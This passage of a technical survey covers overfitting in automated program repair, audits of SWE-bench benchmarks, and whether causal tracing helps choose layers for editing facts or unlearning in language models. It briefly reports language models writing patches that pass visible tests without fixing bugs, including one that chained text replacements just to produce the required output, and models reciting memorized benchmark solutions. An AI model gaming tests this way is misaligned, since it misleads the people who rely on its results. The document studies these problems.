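A good location reduces w, the number of wrong candidates, but it may also increase p, the share of them that pass. Suppose the tool is given the faulty line, which leaves 100 candidates, including both correct ones. If 2% of the wrong ones still pass, only about two get through, and an accepted patch has an even chance of being right. But a change at the faulty line is more likely to affect the failing test than a change somewhere irrelevant. If 20% of the wrong candidates there pass, about 20 get through, and the chance that an accepted patch is right falls back to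 9%. The results for kPAR suggest that the real effect is between these two cases. Having the exact lines raised the share of its plausible patches that were correct from 37% to 65%.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted candidate patches for 69 of GenProg's 105 bugs, leaving out 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes in what the program did. For each bug, they built 16 search spaces for SPR and its successor Prophet by varying how many statements the tools could change and in what ways. None of the spaces contained a correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and none contained more than one for another 15.

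In the parts of the search spaces that the tools could cover in 12 hours, plausible patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP the ratio was only tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which is at least ten times as large as that of any other program in the set.

A random choice would nearly always be wrong at those odds, but SPR and Prophet do better by testing candidates in a chosen order. Their standard search spaces contained correct patches for 19 bugs. SPR orders candidates by hand-written rules, and its first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these bugs. Prophet learned its order from patches that people had written, and its first passing patch was correct for 15. The ordering adds information that the tests don't contain. When Long and Rinard enlarged the search spaces, correct patches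 became available for more bugs, but the tools often found correct patches for fewer bugs, because testing took longer and more wrong patches passed before the tools got to a correct one.

### Language models and their benchmarks

Language models are trained on a great deal of human code, so their first attempt at a patch is usually much better than a random edit. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) measured how much overfitting remains, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models that are now well behind the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The Agentless pipeline wrote a patch from each bug report, and a separate system wrote a visible test from the same report. With Claude, 229 patches passed the visible test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the visible test and 58 of them (33.0%) failed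 the hidden ones.

When a patch failed the visible test, the researchers let the model revise the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds. This gave Claude another 22 patches that passed, but about two thirds of them failed the hidden tests, and the number of solved tasks rose by only four overall. In one task about quotation marks in astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the revised patch called a text-replacement function three times in a row just to produce the output the test required. Hiding the test from the model and telling it only that the patch had failed did not clearly help, although a benefit would be hard to detect with so few cases.

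These percentages assume that a patch is wrong if it fails a hidden test, which is not always true. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was that the tests required specific details of the original developer's code. In one task, a diagram tool has to be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it has no function with that name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not specify. For example, a task for sympy, a mathematics library,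 describes one bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

OpenAI did not pick the 138 tasks at random, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10% for its error rate. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite parts of some tasks or their solutions from training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

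OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. Some of the tests were too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that would let an incomplete repair pass, while OpenAI's automated review put the share at 4.1%.

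Most of the experiments on localization hints used these benchmarks. Bad tests distort success rates both with and without hints, so they should distort the comparison between the two less. Memorized solutions are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a model that has memorized a patch can reproduce it without a hint about its location.

A program's maintainers can judge a patch without relying on tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches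 that passed the tests.

Half is too high an estimate of how many were wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, but others only for poor style, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found valid patches for only one task. This seems more reassuring than OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small, and a patch that fails an unfair test may well be wrong anyway.

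### Finding the right answer for a new test

Each test added to strengthen a weak set needs an input and the right output. A computer can generate the inputs, such as thousands of random lists for `mean`, but the faulty program can't be trusted to supply the outputs. For the list 3, 9, 15 it returns 8, so a tool that recorded its behaviour would write a test that passes only if the result is 8, and a correct patch would fail. Software engineers call a source of right outputs an oracle.

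Some oracles are easy to obtain but catch only some errors. A tool can reject any patch that makes the program crash or misuse memory without being given the correct output, but it would not catch a wrong average. Smith and colleagues could generate complete tests only because the instructor had already written a working solution to each assignment. As the median program shows, even correct answers don't help much if the inputs are badly chosen. Patches guided by the generated tests did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated ones.

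Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated about 4.5 million tests from developers' repaired versions of Java programs in Defects4J, using those versions as the oracle. They ran the tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches that people had judged wrong (72%) and raised false alarms on 6 of the 257 correct ones. The tests also showed that 10 patches researchers had counted as correct were wrong. Human judgment needs such a check, because when three tools produced an identical patch for one bug in a charting library, one tool's evaluators labelled it correct, another's labelled it wrong and the third's labelled it unknown.

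This works well for scoring repair tools on bugs that someone has already fixed, but it can't be used on a new bug, because the oracle is what the tool is trying to produce. Qi and colleagues made the same point about inputs that trigger a fault, noting that the easiest way to get the right output may often be to fix the program by hand and run it.

Holding back some existing tests avoids the need for new answers, but it leaves the tool with fewer tests to guide it, which made the patches worse in Smith and colleagues' experiment. The held-out tests also stop being independent once someone uses them to choose between patches or to send the tool back to try again, because the accepted patch was then selected for passing them. Smith and colleagues tried two remedies that need no extra tests. Trimming unnecessary changes from GenProg's patches made no difference, and letting several patches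 for the same bug vote on each output made almost none.

ClearView repairs running programs with a more limited goal, which is to stop an attack and keep the program running, so it doesn't need the correct output for the attack. It learns conditions that usually hold during normal runs. When an attack breaks one of them, it tries patches that restore the condition and keeps one that lets the program continue. Qi and colleagues report that it stopped attacks on nine of ten security holes in the Firefox browser, and that at least four of the nine patches were correct. The method suits crashes and break-ins, but a program that returns the wrong average with no other sign of failure doesn't trigger a repair.

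A patch-correctness classifier, which predicts from the code whether a plausible patch is correct, doesn't need an oracle either. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2,274 labelled patches for Defects4J. They first trained BERT, a small language model, to give similar vectors to pieces of code that do the same thing in different ways, such as a `for` loop and the equivalent `while` loop. ComPass uses BERT to turn the code before and after a patch into two vectors, and a second network classifies the pair. ComPass classified 88% of the patches correctly. It classified 11% of the wrong patches as correct, including one that added a check for missing input where the input could never be missing.

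The 88% may overstate the classifier's ability. Developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches in the data, whereas repair tools produced all the wrong ones. The classifier could therefore score well partly by recognizing human programming style, which would not help it pick the correct patch from several produced by the same tool.

Even if ComPass performs that well on a tool's output, the share of accepted patches that are right still depends on how many wrong candidates the tool produces. ComPass's published figures imply that it keeps about 88% of correct patches and lets through about 11% of wrong ones. In the made-up example, with 2 correct and 20 wrong patches, it would raise the chance that an accepted patch is right from 9% to about 44%. With 200 wrong patches for each correct one, a ratio within the range Long and Rinard measured, the chance would still be under 4%.

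## Editing stored facts at the layer where they are traced

A single fact is among the simplest things to change in a language model. The person requesting the change supplies the right answer, and researchers can make the same edit at every layer and compare the results. Facts are therefore a good test of whether knowing where something is stored helps to change it. The best-known experiments use a localization method called causal tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with an editing method called ROME.

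### Restoring one activation at a time

Causal tracing needs a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first step is to run the prompt normally and record the activations. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

The second step is to run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. The third step repeats the noisy run with one change. At a chosen token and layer, the researchers overwrite the activation with its value from the normal run, and the later layers continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information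 that the noise had destroyed. Doing this for every token and layer gives a map of where that information is. The effect at token t and layer ℓ is

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

where o is the right answer, s_noise is the subject with noise added, r is the rest of the prompt, and v is the restored activation. Dividing by the probability lost to the noise turns this into a fraction. If restoring some activation brought "Seattle" back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, which is half of the 0.922 that was lost.

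Activation patching is the general technique of copying an activation from one run into another. The second run can use a different prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, instead of added noise. Ablation tests whether the answer depends on an activation, while restoring an activation tests how far it can bring back the answer when the subject is still corrupted.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single point recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"). Some late layers also mattered at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position.

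Restoring the outputs of MLP blocks at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention modules. One block contributes too little to measure, so these tests restore about ten neighbouring layers at a time. A peak at layer 15 could therefore come from anywhere between about layers 10 and 20.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream but kept the MLP blocks' outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those layers must have been working through the MLP blocks above them. Keeping the attention outputs at their noisy values instead made no such difference. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognize the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

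### From the trace to an edited layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes W, the second weight matrix in one MLP block. It treats W as a memory that stores pairs of key and value vectors. The key is the vector of neuron activations that enters W, and it represents the subject. The value is the vector that comes out, and it represents the information retrieved about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a value that leads to the output "Paris".

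It gets the key, k\*, by running the subject after about 50 short random texts and averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token. It finds the value, v\*, by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until the model predicts "Paris" when the MLP block outputs that vector. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else. Only then does ROME change the matrix:

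$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur. Λ is the difference between the wanted value and the current one, scaled so that the edited matrix produces the wanted value. The update has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row.

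Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)⊤k, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. Suppose keys had only two entries, C were the identity matrix, and k\* were (1, 0). A subject with key (0, 1) would be unaffected, while one with key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. Including C makes the update disturb common keys as little as possible.

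The formula works for any layer, so Meng and colleagues used the trace to choose which one to edit. It had pointed to the middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store a fact equally well, so they edited only one. When they tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, the edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18. They took the match with the trace as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored.

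ROME worked well by the standards of the time. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each replace a true answer with a false one. This is the reverse of a repair, but it ensures that the new answer isn't already the likelier one before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became likelier than the true one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer stayed ahead 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts, but left the true answer ahead for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. On zsRE, a benchmark whose new answers are correct, ROME succeeded in 99.8% of cases.

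*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) develops ROME into MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. MEMIT first finds the change in the residual stream that would produce each new answer. It then edits the chosen layers in order, dividing whatever change is still needed equally among the layers left. ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, but MEMIT finds a compromise that fits thousands of new pairs while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT, compared with 50.2% with ROME, which made the same edits one after another.

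### The same comparison, fact by fact

Tracing and editing matched in GPT-2 XL when averaged over many facts, which could happen even if an individual fact's trace gave no guidance on where to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues found that many individual facts in GPT-J had traces that peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME still changed these facts.

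To measure the relationship, they took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

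$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the false answer went from a probability of 0.02 to 0.98, for example, the score would be 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

Edits at layer 6 did slightly worse on the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, whereas it should be positive if editing a fact where it is stored helps. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

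Hase and colleagues also used regression to test how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. They measured this with R², the proportion of the variation in the score that a prediction accounts for. The layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, which is 0.001 more than the layer alone.

The 0.947 probably reflects one very bad layer rather than a general need to choose the right one. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation has to come from edits at the last layer. The result may therefore support little more than avoiding that layer. Scores at the other layers were so close to the maximum that there was also little variation left for tracing to predict.

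The results for paraphrases are a better test because the edited layer leaves more variation for tracing to explain. The layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in how well edits carried over to reworded prompts. Tracing alone accounted for 0.1%, and adding it to the layer raised the variation explained by 2.4 percentage points. That gain is statistically significant but far too small to justify using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

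Another possibility was that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The R² was 0.927 with the edited layer as the only predictor and 0.929 when the tracing effect was added. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for facts from zsRE, and when they located facts by ablation instead of tracing.

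Causal tracing still has some use for editing. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the last subject token, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. But they found that once the token and type of module are chosen, tracing an individual fact gives almost no further help in choosing the layer.

### Making the editing task more like tracing

CounterFact edits insert a new answer, whereas tracing measures how the model arrives at the old one. Hase and colleagues suspected this mismatch might explain their result, so they designed four other editing tasks, which they illustrated with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers. The table gives the range of results across these four methods.

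| Task | Wanted answer | R² from layer alone | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | "Sweden" | 0.677–0.947 | 0.001–0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy | 0.067–0.751 | 0–0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Anything but "Spain" | 0.643–0.925 | 0–0.003 |
| Fact amplification | "Spain", with a higher probability | 0.383–0.905 | 0–0.011 |
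| Fact forcing | "Spain", even though the subject is noisy | 0.345–0.697 | 0.003–0.032 |

Fact erasure seems the likeliest to benefit from localization, since removing something should be easier if one knows where it is. But tracing added at most 0.003. (Making an answer improbable isn't the same as removing the knowledge, a problem for work on unlearning.)

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which adds the same kind of noise to the subject as tracing does and tries to raise the probability of the same answer. It added 0.027 with one layer fine-tuned and 0.032 with five. The noise seems to explain this, because fact amplification also aims for the right answer, but without noise, and showed less of a relationship. Even in fact forcing, always editing a layer in the early-to-middle range worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The task also has no obvious practical use, since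 nobody needs a model to answer correctly when noise obscures the subject.

### Why an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues conclude that the place where a fact is traced need not be the best place to edit it. Tracing shows where the model carries information about the fact as it processes a prompt, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the answer.

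Their suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. A large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 could outweigh a fact that the model normally picks up over layers 16 to 20, and so could an edit above those layers. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this as a hypothesis that would be surprising if true, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

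The way ROME finds v\* makes overriding easy. ROME uses gradient descent to find any vector that leads to "Paris" when the chosen layer outputs it, whether or not that layer had anything to do with "Seattle". Similarly, a repair program that accepts any patch passing one test can succeed in places unrelated to the fault.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more detailed explanation. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of an MLP block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the block's output. Information about the subject reaches each block through the residual stream and shows up in these silent directions, even if the block doesn't use it. Other directions are dormant, meaning they would change the model's answer if activated but normally vary little from one subject to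 the next. Combining a silent direction with a dormant one gives a direction that both responds to the subject and changes the answer, even in a block that ordinarily plays no part in producing that answer.

The paper demonstrates this with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The experimenters searched for a direction in one MLP block and copied the activation along it from a prompt about the Colosseum, which could make the model answer "Rome". Copying the block's entire activation had almost no effect, and neither did copying along the same direction after they removed its silent part. In a separate task, the search found an effective direction even after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

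ROME's edits are much the same. The row in its update responds to the subject, and the column changes the answer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, all above the traced peak at layer 15, the experimenters closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the silent part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. This supports the idea that an edit can use information passing through a layer that the model doesn't use there. On this account, ROME should work in any MLP block between the layers that write information about the subject and those that read it.

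The experimenters measured only the edited answer and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, not whether related facts changed as they should. They do not regard the dormant pathway as a fault in ROME, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. The 16 random attention heads that could often be steered towards truthful answers illustrate the same problem.

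### Newer models

Hase and colleagues tested two models that are now very old, using short English prompts, and localized facts only to groups of layers. They warned that larger models, other kinds of knowledge and other methods might give different results. Later experiments cover newer models, but most still use short statements of fact as prompts and compare averages over many facts.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much choosing a layer separately for each fact could improve editing. Using a corrected version of ROME, they edited every fact at every layer and kept the best result for each fact. They compared these results with those from the single layer that did best on average. On zsRE with LLaMA2-7B, rewrite accuracy was 96.9% with the best layer for each fact and 96.7% with the single layer. On CounterFact with Gemma3-12B, both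 reached 100%.

Even perfect localization of individual facts could not have improved rewrite accuracy by more than these differences. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, at 6.4 points for GPT-2 XL and 7.6 for Gemma3-12B, so localization could help somewhat with harder edits. But the per-fact figures are slightly too high, because each is the best result from dozens of attempts and partly reflects luck.

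The best fixed layer was in a different part of each model, so it still has to be found for each one. Datta and colleagues compared causal tracing with their own method, which computes two gradients for each layer. One gives the direction of change in the layer's weights that would make the old answer more likely, and the other does the same for the new answer. The method multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, adds up the products, and chooses the layer with the highest total over a sample of facts.

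In GPT-2 XL, their choice of layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 74.8% on WikiBio, compared with 68.9% for the layer chosen by tracing. Neither method found the best fixed layer, which would have given 82.6%. Across four of the datasets and three editing methods, their overall score for GPT-2 XL was only about 2% better than with tracing, though the advantage was larger for Gemma3-12B. Their method may do better because it takes the new answer into account, while tracing uses only the old one.

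Tracing still chose better layers than random selection did, which suggests that it gives some useful information about a model as a whole. The difference varied by model. On zsRE, the average rewrite accuracy at three random layers of LLaMA2-7B was 95.8%, compared with 96.3% at the layer chosen by gradients. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 82.0% and 95.4%, though three random layers are a small control for either model.

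For Meta's Llama 3 models, tracing leads to roughly the right region but not to the best layer. *Moir* (2026), which presents a new editing method, traced facts in Llama-3.1-8B to layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 4. But *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) tested edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B, because Hase and colleagues' result had given reason not to rely on tracing, and found that layer 1 did best on many of the measures. Layer 1 also did best on many measures for Llama-2, for which an earlier paper had recommended layer 5.

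Many researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as *Moir* shows. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also follows the original convention and edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but it compares eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts as well. This comparison is a sensible precaution and takes little extra work for a model of this size.

One recent result looks more favourable to tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3, on tasks that combine images and text. Layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures. Most of the differences were under half a point, but one generalization score rose from 70.9 to 75.0. Choosing layers separately for each input raised that score to 76.3 but lowered another generalization score from 93.3 to 91.1.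 This is some evidence that localizing individual cases can help. But the last few layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the last layer of GPT-J, and the paper doesn't test random layers or the best fixed layers for comparison.

### Other modules and finer parts

Tracing doesn't always point to MLP blocks. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, restoring the earliest attention modules had more effect than restoring MLP blocks. But different tests gave conflicting results for the same models. When Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream while keeping the early attention modules at their noisy values, the effect barely fell. Removing the modules' outputs altogether, however, again suggested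 that attention was important.

Editing MLP blocks can work well even in Qwen, a family of models where some traces favour attention modules as the main location of facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), MEMIT edited MLP layers 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and succeeded on all 500 facts. The comparison with Choe and colleagues' results isn't exact, because the Qwen models they feature have 1.5 billion weights, and in Park and Jo's own trace of the larger model, MLP blocks had the main role and early attention a secondary one.

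There is less evidence about editing parts smaller than a layer. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with Knowledge Neurons, a method that uses gradients to find individual neurons associated with a fact and then changes their outgoing weights. In GPT-2 XL, Knowledge Neurons made the false answer more likely than the true one in 28.7% of cases, only a little more than the 22.2% in the unedited model. Either the neurons or the change made to them could have been wrong, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of location mattered. The experiments on silent directions raise a different concern. A search over single directions has so many to choose from that it can find one that works in a block the model doesn't use for the task.

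### An edit that fails at the right layer

Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. They compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of the same size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using causal tracing, they found that early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token played the main role in recalling facts in all four models. For the two diffusion models, they checked this with gradients and by ablating MLP blocks, and both checks agreed closely with tracing (rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98).

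Park and Jo also moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through the layers of each diffusion model and measured its success at every position. In LLaDA, success rose and fell with the tracing effect, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined. These correlations compare layer averages, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds for individual facts. But they do show that even when localization methods agree on a location, it may not be the best place to edit. Park and Jo chose the layers for all four models by testing edits directly, and settled on layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both diffusion models.

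Even at these layers, many edits failed in the diffusion models. In LLaDA, edits worked for 92% of new answers that were one token long. On a second dataset with longer answers, the success rate was 59.5% for two tokens, 32.5% for three and 26.5% for four. The model often produced only part of the new answer. When the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", it sometimes wrote "dance" instead.

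Park and Jo traced the failures to the way they had computed the edit. MEMIT had optimized the new value with every token of the answer blank, but LLaDA fills in the tokens over several steps, and the edit could stop working once the first token was in place. Including partly completed answers in the optimization restored much of the lost performance. This changed the value that the edit wrote into the model, but the location was already suitable.

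## Fine-tuning and unlearning limited to located weights

ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to the weights directly. Fine-tuning finds the change through training, but researchers can still restrict it to chosen weights by freezing the rest. Most experiments of this kind concern unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows particular knowledge, such as a private phone number. The most reliable method is to train a new model without that data, but this is too expensive for a large model, so researchers adjust the existing one and try to limit other damage. If the unwanted knowledge sits in a small set of weights, it makes sense to change only those.

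### Training through a mask

In each step of ordinary training, a program computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of error) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, that limits this step. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the masked step as

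$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\bigl(m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t)\bigr)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the size of the step and m for the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a model has three weights, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, with gradients 2, −1 and 4, and η is 0.1. An ordinary step would change the weights to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. With the mask (1, 0, 0), only the first weight changes, and the result is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8.

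The frozen weights still help compute the model's output, so training can adjust the free weights to cancel what the frozen ones contribute.

The loss for unlearning usually has two parts. One penalizes the model for still giving the answers in a forget set, and the other penalizes it for losing the answers in a retain set, which is a sample of what it should keep. The simplest version, Gradient Difference, trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.

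### How attribution methods choose the weights

An attribution method scores each weight, or group of weights, by its connection with the forget set, and those with the highest scores form the mask. SalUn, a method for image classifiers, picks the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, ignoring the sign. In the example above, it would pick the third weight first. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would alter the error on the forget set a lot, not that the weight stores the information.

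For language models, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three methods that score larger units called value vectors. A value vector is the set of outgoing weights of one neuron in an MLP block. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The first method, Activations, multiplies the size of the activation a by the length of the vector v and averages the result over tokens, which favours the vectors that add most to the block's output. MemFlex computes two gradients for each vector, one from the forget set with the answers randomly replaced and one from the retain set. It chooses vectors whose forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. WAGLE estimates how much changing each weight would help forgetting and subtracts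 a penalty for the harm the change would do to retention.

### Measuring forgetting against retention

Any model will forget a phone number if training damages it enough. Two methods can also stop at different points, with one forgetting more and the other retaining more, so a single pair of forgetting and retention scores for each may not show which is better. Lee and colleagues compared methods over the whole range from no unlearning to nearly complete forgetting.

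They measured memory by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest correctly. If it needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.6. Unlearning should lower extraction strength on the forget set and leave it high on the retain set. After making a model forget the forget set almost completely, they mixed its weights with the original ones in 21 proportions to get models with increasing degrees of forgetting. Plotting retention against forgetting for these models gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off.

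Their second measure holds the amount of damage constant. It measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a model never trained on that set, at the point on the way to full unlearning where the model's general usefulness has dropped to 95% of its original value. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

### Random vectors against located ones

The knowledge to forget came from TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Lee and colleagues used 10% of it as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. For each method, they trained the 10% of value vectors with the highest scores, using the same unlearning loss. As a control, they trained a random 10% of value vectors and averaged the results over three draws.

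| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B, area | Llama 3.1 8B, forgetting at 95% usefulness | OLMo 2 7B, area | OLMo 2 7B, forgetting at 95% usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in every column, though some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On Llama, for example, WAGLE's area was 0.004 below the random average, and the random draws varied by about that much. But nothing in the table suggests that locating the knowledge helped.

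Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE and MemFlex to score whole vectors, which might have put the two methods at a disadvantage. They therefore reran WAGLE on Llama in three other ways: with 5% of the vectors, with a different loss, and with its original procedure of scoring individual weights. WAGLE's area was larger than the random average by 0.005 in the first two reruns and smaller in the third, and its forgetting at 95% usefulness was worse in all three. The third rerun is a weak test of location because WAGLE's original procedure trains 80% of the weights, and a random 80% will on average include four fifths of the ones WAGLE would choose.

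### Planting the knowledge first

Localization could still be useful if these three methods had identified the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created an oracle location, one known to be right because they had put the knowledge there. They first trained all of a model's weights on the retain set alone. Next they taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally they made the model unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by training the vectors that held it and once by training a different random 10%.

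The experiments used two models and four unlearning losses. One loss directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, with more weight on tokens the model is confident about. NPO treats these answers as examples of bad responses, and DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction.

Two measures for each model and loss gave 16 comparisons. The oracle vectors did better in nine and the random vectors in seven, but no difference was statistically significant (p-values from 0.31 to 0.72). A test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, also showed no significant difference with one loss (p = 0.44).

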